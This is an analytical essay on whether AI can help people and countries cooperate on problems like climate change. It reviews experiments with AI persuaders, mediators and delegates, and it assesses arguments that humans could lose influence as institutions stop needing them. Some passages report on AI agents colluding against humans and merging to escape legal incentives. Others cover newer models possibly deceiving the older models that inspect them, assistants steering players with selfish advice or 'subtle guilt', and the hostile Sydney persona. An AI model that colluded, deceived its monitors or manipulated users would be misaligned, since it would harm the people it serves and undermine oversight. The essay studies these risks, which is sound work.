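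A right to refuse creates the opposite problem, holdouts. If the filter costs $700, the workshop will pay up to $700 for permission to keep smoking, and the 50 households would accept $500 in total. But if all of them must agree and one demands $250, the total rises to $740 and the deal fails.

Krier proposes a bargaining club. Each household privately states the least it would accept, software turns these figures into one offer, and everyone gets the same price. He argues that a household gains nothing by exaggerating, but this is true only if its figure doesn't affect the price. When everyone has to agree, the price must satisfy the household that asks for the most, which can therefore raise its own payment from $10 to $14 before the workshop walks away. Krier's other proposals seem stronger. People who keep naming extreme prices would pay a tax on them, and a group that blocks a project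 would compensate those who lose out as a result. A city could enforce rules like these, but the ten countries have nobody to collect the tax.

No mediator can offer all ten countries as much as each could get by free-riding. A country that drops out while the others cut gets 9. Matching that for all ten would take 90, and full cooperation provides only 60.

The countries could still succeed if they could credibly threaten to let the contract lapse when anyone stays out. ARIA hopes that AI agents will be able to bind themselves to future actions in ways that others can verify. But commitments made by AI agents would not stop nine governments that had let one treaty lapse from signing another a week later.

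### Promises without an enforcer

According to the economist Daron Acemoglu, Coase's argument works poorly in politics because people with power can't make credible promises when no court can enforce them. Rulers often block reforms that would make their country richer, because the reforms would weaken them. In principle, those who gain from a reform could pay the rulers to step aside. But once the rulers have gone, nobody can force the new government to keep paying, and rulers who stay can take back whatever they promised to share.

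Suppose a government offers a coal region $1 billion a year for twenty years if it closes its mines. After the mines close, the region has little left to bargain with, and a later government can cancel the payments. Faster negotiation does not remove this risk, so miners who foresee it may oppose a deal that would leave everyone better off.

Krier accepts this objection but replies that public records of every deal would make it more embarrassing for politicians to break one, and that AI could audit public spending, look for corruption and settle disputes with the state. These measures could help considerably in countries where voters and courts can punish a government, but elsewhere they would mostly provide a better record of the promises that governments broke.

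His proposal also depends on a state that enforces contracts, protects basic rights and stops people who can't be bargained with, such as someone planning to release a pathogen. No such authority exists between countries, and Krier says only that agents might "perhaps one day" help with disputes between states. His ideas are more promising for climate policy within a country, where a developer's agent could, for instance, quickly work out what a village would accept for hosting a wind farm or a power line. An AI that governments could not switch off might enforce agreements between countries, but people might then lose control of it.

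### People missing from the bargain

An agreement that suits everyone who signed it can still be bad for the public. The outcome depends heavily on who had which rights at the start. Krier gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs the cash. Krier thinks democratic politics should decide the starting rights, and he wants people to settle some community matters by equal votes instead of money.

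He also suggests public funding for basic delegates, much as some countries pay for public defenders, and expects good delegates to become cheap, noting that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The comparison with phones may not hold. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent might perform better with more computing power, in which case people would pay more for one when the stakes were higher. Another reader of the essay worried that stronger agents could cheat the payment system, and that AI agents might differ in ability much more than people do.

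People who are not yet born have no delegate. Suppose a cut costs 6 and is worth 10, but half of that benefit goes to future generations. Even if people alive today bargain perfectly, they won't pay 6 for something worth 5 to them. The World Economic Forum article mentions a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, whose tools include models that simulate the interests of future generations. Such a model could show negotiators what is at stake, but it has nothing to offer in return for a cut, and living people would choose its instructions. A parliament could give it a budget or a veto, but future generations would then depend on the same politicians who now find it hard to pay for distant benefits.

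### Cartels, plotters and deals between AIs

Tools that help people cooperate also help them cooperate against others. Members of an oil cartel have a collective-action problem, since each can profit by secretly pumping more than its quota. A confidential AI inspector could catch those that cheat. Oil would then cost more, which might reduce emissions, but at the expense of everyone who buys it.

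People planning a coup need to find out who would join them without giving themselves away. A confidential matchmaking service could solve this by revealing names only once enough people had signed up. Citizens planning a mass protest could use the same service, so letting the authorities search it for plotters would expose the protesters too.

If Olson was right that small groups organise more easily than large ones, large groups have more to gain from AI tools that make organising easier. That is a reason to think these tools would do more good than harm. However, it applies only to problems caused by transaction costs. When five companies fix a price, each has a lot at stake, but each of their millions of customers still has a reason to leave the complaining to others.

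AI agents could also cooperate against the people they work for. ARIA warns that teaching agents cryptography might allow those with the wrong goals to "collude and cartelise against humans". Wei Dai, a computer engineer, has been writing about a related possibility since his 2008 post *trade or merge?*. Two companies that want to work together can trade, which means bargaining and enforcing contracts, or merge, which makes it harder to keep managers and staff working for the owners. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive for AIs.

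In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai describes how two AIs could cooperate by merging. If each has a utility function, a formula that scores how good every outcome is by its goals, they could become a single agent that uses a weighted combination of both formulas, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other. They would then not need contracts or courts to prevent conflict between them.

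This would undermine the economist Robin Hanson's argument that people could live comfortably alongside far more capable machines. Hanson reasoned that if the machines relied on the same laws to deal with one another as with people, they would have a reason to keep those laws working. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would have no such reason. He added that an AI that people can shut down could probably not merge with one that they can't, so its owners might fall behind less careful rivals.

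Today's AI systems can't merge in this way, because they are neural networks and nobody can extract a clear utility function from one and combine it with another's. Their ability to cooperate will probably improve gradually, which would give people some time to notice. But agents may not need to merge to become powerful together. Krier co-wrote a paper arguing that human-level general ability might first appear in groups of cooperating agents, none of which has it alone (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Séb Krier, continued*, 2025). The paper calls for safeguards designed for that case.

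A climate treaty could have this problem if the ten delegates, the mediator, the arbitrator and the inspector all ran on models from two or three companies. Governments could repeat each inspection with a different company's model and with an older model that is probably too weak to deceive them. They could then have people investigate any disagreement. These checks would offer less protection if the older models could no longer understand what the newer ones were doing.

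## Experiments on AI and cooperation in groups

Researchers have begun to test whether AI helps people cooperate, mostly with volunteers who play short games online for a few dollars. Depending on the experiment, the AI persuades people to contribute, mediates between them, acts as their delegate, or joins the group as a member.

### The collective-risk game

Many of these experiments use the collective-risk game, the standard laboratory model of climate change, which the biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues introduced in 2008. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common pot. If the pot holds €120 by the end, everyone keeps the money they have not paid in. If it falls short, they lose that money too with a known probability, which represents the risk of a climate catastrophe.

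If all six players pay a fair share of €20, each keeps €20. If nobody pays and the risk is 90%, each has a one-in-ten chance of keeping €40, worth €4 on average, so paying is much better. At a risk of 10%, paying nothing is worth €36 on average, so the group does better to gamble. At 50%, the two choices are equally good.

Even at a risk of 90%, only five of Milinski's ten groups reached the target. Groups that failed often missed it narrowly. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012) call this the worst possible outcome, because the players had paid almost as much as success would have cost.

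Cooperation is easier in this game than in the ten-country example because the players have a known target. Suppose the other five players have paid €100 between them and the risk is 90%. The sixth player keeps €20 by paying the last €20, but would keep only €4 on average by paying nothing. A player whose payment decides the outcome does better by paying, whereas a country in the ten-country example always does better by dropping out. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that players cooperated to avoid a dangerous threshold when they knew where it was, but that cooperation collapsed when they didn't. Governments don't know exactly how much warming would be catastrophic, so success in this game probably overstates what they would achieve.

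The experimenter also enforces the rules, which nobody does between countries. Players can't fake their payments or refuse to hand over money they have lost, and they don't answer to a parliament or voters. None of the experiments below involved sovereign states, an agreement that was hard to enforce, or large stakes. They are evidence about how AI changes the behaviour of people who have already accepted the rules.

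### Persuasion

Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, tested whether an AI assistant could persuade people to contribute more to a group target. They recruited 1,283 people for 307 games, usually with five players each. Every game had five rounds, each with its own target. Players received 10 tokens per round and had to contribute an average of 6 each to meet the target. If the group fell short, players had an 80% chance of losing the tokens they had kept.

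People in the control groups decided how much to contribute. The others named an amount, then either read a fixed message in favour of high contributions or chatted with an AI assistant for at least 30 seconds, after which they could change the amount. Møller and colleagues instructed some assistants to encourage larger contributions and others to encourage smaller ones. Each kind had a general version and a version that tailored its arguments to the player's answers to a questionnaire about how much they cared about other people's gains.

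| Group | Average contribution, tokens | Targets met, out of 5 | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 6.30 | 3.75 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 6.35 | 3.76 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative AI, general | 6.62 | 4.29 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative AI, tailored | 6.57 | 4.20 | $0.71 |
| Selfish AI, general | 5.62 | 2.54 | $0.54 |
| Selfish AI, tailored | 5.41 | 2.04 | $0.49 |

The cooperative assistants raised the success rate from 75% of rounds to about 85%, but most of their effect came in the first round and then faded, even though they kept talking to the players in every round. The selfish assistants lowered the success rate to 51%, or 41% with tailored arguments, and their effect lasted throughout the game. They lowered the average contribution by less than one token, but because the control groups contributed only slightly more than they needed to, a drop that small was enough to make many groups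 fail.

Møller and colleagues warn that hostile actors could use the same kind of persuasion to break up cooperation. They also suggest that selfish behaviour may be easier to entrench than cooperation, but their results have a simpler explanation. The control groups already succeeded three times out of four, so the cooperative assistants had little room to improve on that. The selfish assistants also asked for larger changes, typically 2 or 3 tokens less, while the cooperative ones asked for about 1 token more. The warning about hostile actors is more convincing, because a group that is only just cooperating is easy to push into failure whichever kind of persuasion is stronger.

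The selfish assistants gave their users bad advice. A player who pays less can gain if the others make up the difference, but here everyone in the group heard the same arguments, and the tailored version reduced the average bonus by 28%. Something similar could happen if millions of people relied on the same few assistants and each assistant promoted the interests of whichever user it was advising.

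Earlier experiments, in which AI gave players information or strategic advice, mostly found little or no effect on cooperation. This fits the ten-country example, in which the countries fail to cooperate even though they understand their situation perfectly. The cooperative assistants in this experiment also used emotional pressure. Their instructions for dealing with players who already cared about others included "subtle guilt about disappointing the team". People might object to this pressure even if they approved of the result.

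### Mediation

The best-known experiment on AI mediation tested the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement by reasoning together under fair conditions. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system picks the draft with the broadest predicted support, the members criticise it, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new version.

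More than 5,000 people in Britain took part. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided after the discussion than before. The human mediators were other participants, so this is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with an experienced diplomat.

Supporting a statement also doesn't require spending any money, so six players could all endorse a sentence about the importance of filling the pot and still keep their money. The Habermas Machine study is evidence that AI can find words that people with different opinions will accept, which would help with some of the drafting at a climate summit. The study did not test whether people who had agreed on the words would then pay for anything.

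Later work has extended AI mediation to bargaining. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 study in which AI moderation made a negotiation seem fairer and more efficient to participants. Their own experiment is part of newer research in which AI makes the decisions itself.

### Delegates that follow a fixed program

A delegate might help people keep their promises. If players have to program it before the game starts, anger at a free-rider can't make them stop paying.

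Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, found some support for this in groups of six with a 90% risk. When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When each person chose one of five ready-made programs to play for them, 13 of 15 groups did, and when people adjusted the program's settings themselves, 7 of 8 did. With so few groups, two more successes among the human groups would have raised their success rate from 67% to 83%, almost as high as with delegates. Groups that mixed people with programs from successful groups did no better than people alone, with 11 of 16 reaching the target.

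A larger experiment suggested the opposite. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (2025), Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues studied 460 people in groups of four, with a risk of 50%. When players could pay any whole number from 0 to 4 each round, 91% of groups playing for themselves reached the target, compared with about half of groups using delegates. When the only choices were 0, 2 and 4, the researchers found no significant difference between the two kinds of group.

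The delegates paid roughly the right amount on average, but some groups paid far too much and others too little. People who play for themselves can pay more if they notice in the eighth round that the pot is behind. The delegates could respond to what others had paid, but their owners couldn't correct a badly chosen rule until the game was over.

Terrucha and colleagues then surprised the players with a second game. People whose delegates had failed in the first game programmed them to pay more in the second. Groups playing for themselves tended to pay less after a failure, but only seven such groups had failed, which is too few to be sure.

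The larger experiment deserves more weight, but its lower risk may explain part of the disagreement. At a 50% risk, a group that gambles does as well on average as one that reaches the target, so its members have less reason to care about precision. Both results fit the idea that a delegate makes a commitment firmer and harder to correct. A climate treaty would need some firmness and some room for correction. If governments could give their delegates new instructions every year, they could correct mistakes, but they could also back out.

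Delegating to AI may also make cheating easier. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) reviews research showing that people behave more dishonestly when a machine acts for them, partly because the machine may carry out instructions that a human representative would refuse.

### Advisors, coaches and delegates in a negotiation

Zhu and colleagues used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a bargaining game for three players. Each player has chips of several colours, which are worth different amounts to different players. Nobody knows exactly what most of the chips are worth to the others. They take turns proposing swaps, and after nine turns each player keeps any increase in the value of their chips.

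Each of the 243 participants played three games, with a different kind of AI help in each. An advisor suggested a move, which the player could accept or change. A coach commented on a move the player had thought of. A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players could also ignore the AI and act on their own.

In an earlier experiment, groups without AI achieved 54% of the largest possible gain. Groups with access to the delegate achieved about 8 percentage points more, those with the coach 3 and those with the advisor less than 1. Only the delegate's effect was statistically significant. The gain from delegation is plausible but unproven, because the effect stopped being significant once Zhu and colleagues corrected for having tested three kinds of help, and because they did not randomly assign any groups to play without AI at the same time.

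When asked which kind of help they would choose in future, 44% of participants chose the advisor, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none. One participant who chose the advisor liked keeping "full control".

Zhu and colleagues think the advisor and coach helped so little because people changed or ignored good suggestions, often in favour of swaps that looked fair, such as one chip for one chip. Two details make this explanation less certain. The AI took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn, so people were rushed, which would not be a problem at a two-week summit. And when people used AI, their accepted trades were about as valuable with the advisor as with the delegate. Games with the delegate went better mainly because the trades people proposed *without* AI were better in those games, and it is unclear why.

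The figure for groups without AI comes from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), in which 216 people played the same game. In the medium-difficulty version, people achieved 59% of the largest possible gain and groups of 2024 language models achieved 62%. A much simpler program, written for this game, achieved 74% to 80% across the versions. After each accepted or rejected offer, it updated its estimate of what the chips were worth to the other players. No kind of player averaged more than 80%, which fits Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof that private information makes some worthwhile deals fail.

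### Simulations with only AI agents

RICE-N, which Tianyu Zhang and colleagues released in 2022, was an early attempt to simulate whole climate negotiations with AI. It combines a climate model with a model of the world economy divided into regions. An AI agent runs each region and learns by trial and error how much to invest, trade and cut emissions. Zhang and colleagues held a competition in which other researchers proposed rules for the negotiations.

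Under one simple set of rules in the RICE-N simulation, regions ask one another for minimum emission cuts and accept or reject each request. The software then stops a region from cutting less than it agreed to. Regions made larger cuts when they could negotiate this way, but real countries lack such enforcement. RICE-N is therefore more useful for comparing possible treaties than for predicting whether governments would keep them.

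Researchers have since turned to language models, which can play a new game without special training. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), five commercial models played 3,950 collective-risk games. Four of them paid about a fair share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and any payment was a loss. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which strategy would earn more, yet they hardly changed what they paid.

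Huynh and colleagues also placed each model with five partners who never paid anything. One player can pay in at most 40 of the 120 needed, so the group could not reach the target, but no model consistently kept its money. A government would not want such a delegate, because it might keep cutting emissions under a treaty everyone else had abandoned. Telling the models that only their own cash mattered reduced most of their payments at zero risk. With this instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and a fair share at high risk.

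These were relatively cheap models, the kind companies might use to run many agents at once. Stronger models may respond better to incentives, but that would not necessarily make them more cooperative. Huynh and colleagues cite earlier research in which models designed for step-by-step reasoning tended to free-ride.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied what happens when people can choose how selfish their assistants are. They asked three language models to write strategies for three games, including a version of the collective-risk game. Half of the instructions favoured the group and half favoured the user. The models then turned the strategies into 9,216 short programs. In a simulated population of 512 users, users tended to copy others whose assistants earned more. In larger groups, selfish assistants came to dominate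 and everyone ended up with less.

Olson would have expected this of large groups. Huynh and colleagues ran a similar simulation and found that a larger population could favour models that paid their fair share. The two results are compatible because Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population that the groups were drawn from, whereas Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups themselves, from 4 players to 64. Within one group, the player who pays least always earns most, so copying the top earner spreads free-riding. In a population of 30 that plays in groups of six, users can also see that groups of fair payers do better than groups that miss the target. The larger groups that Willis and colleagues tested are closer to the position of the nearly 200 countries at a climate summit.

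In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, Rohit Krishnan and Alex Imas tested whether language-model agents could trade without money. They gave each agent one good and the goal of getting another. Two agents could swap goods directly, but with 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half of the attempts to trade succeeded.

Barter gets harder as a group grows because a direct swap needs two agents who each want what the other has. If 12 agents want goods at random, the owner of the good you want has a one-in-eleven chance of wanting yours. If they don't, you need a chain of trades, and the number of possible chains grows very quickly with the size of the group.

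A central planner helped slightly. Letting the agents issue IOUs did not help much either, and the agents never used them as money, although they could explain why money would be useful. When Krishnan and Imas added money and an exchange where agents could post bids and offers, every agent got what it wanted. Krishnan and Imas do not say which model they used or how many times they ran each version, so the exact percentages mean little. The pattern is still evidence against the hope that enough easy negotiation will make institutions unnecessary. Krier's market of delegates would need somebody to design its rules, and designing them is itself a collective action problem.

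### How people treat AI members of a group

People often cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when people learned they were dealing with bots. Other studies found that people were more willing to exploit a machine than a human and felt less guilty about it.

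Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, measured how being seen as AI might disadvantage someone in a negotiation. In each of ten rounds, three players had to divide 12 points, and any two of them could make a deal that left out the third. All 2,234 participants were human, but each saw their opponents labelled "Human" or "AI" and could not see their own label.

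In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round than those labelled as human. When a player labelled as human faced one opponent with each label, the first offer averaged 3.3 points for the "human" and 2.4 for the "AI". Players labelled as AI were also slightly more likely to be left out of the final deal, but about 71% of the earnings gap came from worse terms in deals that included them, and they earned less even when all three players agreed.

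Some participants read that the AI players were acting on behalf of a person, but this hardly changed the gap, which was £0.15 per round instead of £0.16. This could limit how much AI helps small delegations at climate summits, because the other side may offer less to countries it knows are using AI delegates. However, professional negotiators who know one another might behave differently from strangers online.

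*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) detected no difference in cooperation between participants who believed a bot in their group was human and those who knew it was an AI. The 236 participants played in groups of three people and one bot. In every round, each player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally.

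People paid about the same in either case, and the researchers could rule out an average difference of more than 5 tokens. The group's total in the previous round was a better predictor of what people paid next. Even a bot that never paid anything made little difference. Players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell who had paid what.

Together, these experiments suggest that people treat AI worse when they can single it out, such as when deciding whom to include in a deal. The games differ in other ways, so this may not be the whole explanation. If it is, reporting only total emissions under a treaty would protect countries with AI delegates from this bias, but it would also hide which countries are free-riding.

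Penalties and rewards may do more to increase cooperation with machines. Mutzner and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which people cooperated more with supposed machines when players could punish one another, but still less than they did with humans. The difference disappeared only when players could also reward one another.

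## The argument that institutions would stop needing people

In the collective-risk game, each of the six players has some hold over the others because none of them could fill the shared pot alone. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people similarly influence economies, cultures and governments because these can't run without them. If AI could do the work instead, people might lose that influence even if no AI system ever seized power or disobeyed its owner.

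### Six claims about human influence

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep them that way through both explicit and implicit control.
3. As institutions come to depend less on people, both kinds of control weaken, and the results drift away from what people want.
4. Institutions already reward some things that harm people, such as making media more addictive. AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
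5. Economies, cultures and states influence one another, so a loss of control in one can spread to the others.
6. If control weakens in all of them together, people end up disempowered, perhaps so completely that they can't feed themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved.

The argument depends mostly on the third claim. The reason implicit control would weaken is clear, but the weakening of explicit control needs more explanation, because a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Kulveit and colleagues think explicit control depends on implicit control. Governments respect elections and civil liberties partly because people who refuse to cooperate are hard to rule, and they become easier to rule if the government no longer needs their cooperation.

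*What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is a forerunner of this argument. It starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. An AI system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and counting which ones work, but it can't learn in the same way to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for her. Christiano expected police forces to get better at reducing reported crime rather than actual crime, and companies to get better at raising profits by manipulating customers. People would grow richer for a while, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

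Christiano described what might happen if developers fail to build AI systems that try to do what their users intend. Kulveit and colleagues make a stronger claim, that people could lose control even if developers succeed. Each AI system might faithfully serve the company or ministry that runs it, while those institutions have less and less reason to serve everyone else.

### Wages and customers

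In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. People therefore do most of the buying and most of the producing. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and she can pay for it because someone else pays for her work. If nobody needs her work, the coffee shop no longer has a reason to serve her.

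Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for the new work too. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, also thinks AI's effects could differ from those of earlier automation, because AI automates thinking and can spread around the world quickly. But he thinks the result could be great abundance and unprecedented freedom.

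Rising wages would not prove that the economy will keep needing workers. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow and then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. While some tasks still need people, cheap AI makes those people more productive, which raises their wages. Once few such tasks remain, too many workers compete for them and wages fall.

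Employers also have reasons to switch to AI that don't depend on how good it is. When they hire people, they pay payroll taxes and follow safety and minimum-wage rules, and few similar taxes or rules apply to AI. If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them will train for it, which will give employers more reason to use AI.

### Why careful companies and countries fall behind

Suppose a company sells a product for $100 that costs $95 to make, including $15 for managers who check the decisions of its AI systems. A rival drops the checks, which lowers its costs to $80, and sells the product for $90. If the first company matches that price, it loses $5 on every sale, and if it doesn't, it loses its customers. Its owners may sincerely want to keep people in charge, but they can do so only until their money runs out.

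This happens only if the checks are worth less than they cost. If the managers prevent $20 worth of mistakes per sale, the rival goes out of business instead. Many checks pay for themselves today, but as AI improves, the managers will find fewer mistakes for the same salary, and they may eventually make decisions slower and worse. The only reason left to keep them would be that society benefits from having people in charge, which customers don't pay for.

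A law could require every company to keep the checks. Customers would pay about $10 more, and no company would lose business to a less careful domestic competitor. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. For example, a company might technically comply by having a manager approve a thousand decisions an hour without reading them.

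Countries compete too, and tariffs can't protect a country from a foreign army. Christiano thought that states which tried to slow down would "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". How rapidly depends on how much caution slows growth. Suppose a careful country and its rival start with economies of the same size. If the careful country grows by 3% a year and the rival by 4%, the rival's economy will be about a third larger after thirty years, which many voters might accept. If the growth rates are 5% and 15%, it will be about two and a half times as large after ten years, which a country with a hostile neighbour would find very hard to accept. Nobody yet knows which case is closer to the truth, so the strength of this part of the argument is uncertain.

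Kulveit and colleagues add that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least control. An agreement among countries to keep people in charge would therefore have the same free-rider problem as an agreement to cut emissions.

### Ideas that no longer need human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to cover beliefs, customs, art and media, and they compare the way it changes to evolution. Recipes, crafts and ways of settling disputes spread because they help the people who adopt them. Harmful ideas spread too, but the damage they can do has been limited because an ideology that destroys its followers runs out of people to pass it on. If AI systems wrote, recommended and repeated most of what people read, a destructive idea could survive without human believers.

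Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, a personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, as an early case of something that spread because it was easy for AI to reproduce. Sydney was emotional, defensive and sometimes hostile. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later AI models. A few lines of instructions could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1. The example is weak because people did most of the spreading, and they did it because they found Sydney fascinating.

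The worry about speed is more convincing. Societies took years to learn to recognise spam, online propaganda and addictive apps. AI can produce and test new versions faster than people can learn to resist them. It can also offer endless patience and affection, so some people may come to rely on AI companions for things they once needed from one another.

Culture is still the weakest of the three cases. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. If people raised among AI companions prefer them to human friends, it is hard to say whether they have lost control of their culture or changed it.

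### A strike against a state that does not need workers

Kulveit and colleagues cite historians and political scientists who argue that states created public schools and widened voting rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers and had to offer them something in return.

Suppose a state collects 100 units of revenue, 80 of them from taxes on work. Half the workers go on strike and demand a concession, such as better healthcare, that would cost the state 15. The strike costs it 40, so it does better to give in. Now suppose AI has replaced most workers, and taxes on work supply only 10 of the 100 units. The same strike costs 5, and the state does better to refuse. Even if every worker joined, the strike would cost 10, still less than the concession.

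The amount of revenue that work brings in matters more than its share of the total. If AI raised total revenue to 1,000 and work still supplied 80, a strike by half the workers would still cost the state 40, and the concession would still be worth making. But the state could wait much longer for the strikers to give up, because it would lose 4% of its revenue instead of 40%. Workers therefore lose the most bargaining power if AI lowers their earnings, rather than only making everyone else richer.

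The example leaves out elections, which can make a government give in to people who bring it no revenue. It also leaves out the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders to suppress a protest.

Laws could also become harder for people to influence. If AI systems draft legislation and help judges interpret it, the rules may become too complicated for citizens, or even members of parliament, to follow without AI. People might still vote for the politicians who pass the laws, but with little understanding of what those laws do.

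### How losses in one place spread

The obvious remedy for lost wages is for the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Suppose the state in the example, which gets 10 units of revenue from work and 90 from AI, pays its citizens 40. It depends on their work much less than when that work supplied 80 units, while they now depend on it for income, and it would save money by cutting the payments. The payments solve the economic problem by making people rely even more on a government that needs them less, which Kulveit and colleagues call a shifted burden.

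Other remedies have similar drawbacks. A government that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read. Holding more referendums gives citizens more power over the government, but it also empowers whoever can influence public opinion.

Companies can also turn money into political and cultural influence. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades lobbying governments and promoting smoking. AI companies with far larger profits could do the same to resist limits on AI. But many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned most advertising for them, which suggests that the links between institutions can help to repair a loss of control as well as spread it. Kulveit and colleagues concede that these links neither favour nor oppose human values, so the fifth claim needs a further reason to expect that the damage will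 usually outweigh the repair.

### Oil money as a test

Some governments already get most of their money without taxing their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and the usual examples are oil exporters. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, we would expect such governments to listen less to their people.

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, applies this comparison to AI. They argue that states and companies invest in people because people make them money and can threaten their hold on power. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies would lose the first of these reasons to pay for schools, roads and fair courts. Parents might still want human teachers, but that would not give the state a reason to fund them.

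Oil states differ widely in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and autocrats ruled both. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists whom Drago and Laine cite for these figures, think the difference depends on whether rulers fear a revolt.

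The best-known statistical evidence comes from Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, who studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He found that oil exports lowered a state's score on a 0-to-10 democracy scale by about 1.5 points when they made up as large a share of the economy as in Nigeria or Kuwait. The effect was larger in poor countries. He estimated that a new oilfield producing $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per person was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Large oil discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

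Ross also tested why oil might have this effect. States that relied more on taxes tended to be more democratic, and taking taxes into account reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. This gives some support to the reasoning in the strike example but leaves most of the effect unexplained. The result is also hard to apply to AI, because Ross counted taxes on company profits together with taxes on people's incomes and spending. By his measure, a state that lived on taxes from AI companies would look like one that depends on taxes from its people. His result therefore can't show what happens when taxes on companies replace taxes on people.

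Countries with oil may differ from countries without it in many other ways, so some studies compare each country only with itself at other times. Ross did this and reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, did the same with data going back to 1800 and found no evidence that oil and other resources held back democracy.

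Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic more than twice as often. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in oil money from foreign companies to governments. The companies had kept most of it until the 1970s, when governments took over the oilfields or forced them to accept worse terms.

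If this explanation is right, AI's effects on politics may depend on whether governments or companies keep the profits. Governments that taxed AI companies heavily or took them over could depend less on their people. If the companies kept most of the money, governments might still need their citizens' taxes, but the companies would have more power over governments. Countries without large AI companies might have little to tax in either case.

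Scholars still disagree about how oil affects democracy. Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that its harm to democracy is mostly limited to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that it may have helped democracy elsewhere. Ross (2015) reviewed hundreds of studies and concluded, more narrowly than he originally had, that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer.

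The research on oil thus gives more reason to worry about dictatorships than about established democracies. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and it put its oil money into a national fund now worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine accept this example but doubt that many countries could copy it. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to avoid the same problem with AI.

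They also argue that AI could be worse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI keeps improving. Oil states still need people to run ministries, guard palaces and operate ports. AI and robots might eventually do all of that, and cheap surveillance and armed drones could make a revolt like the one Oman's rulers feared almost impossible. No oil state has been that independent of its people, so the evidence on oil can't fully test the argument.

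Another difference is that oil states sell to foreign customers who have money. If AI took most jobs everywhere, it is unclear who would buy what AI produced. Drago and Laine answer that companies and governments could trade land, energy, computing power and robots with one another, and that rich owners would have expensive projects of their own. Such an economy could keep growing while most people bought very little.

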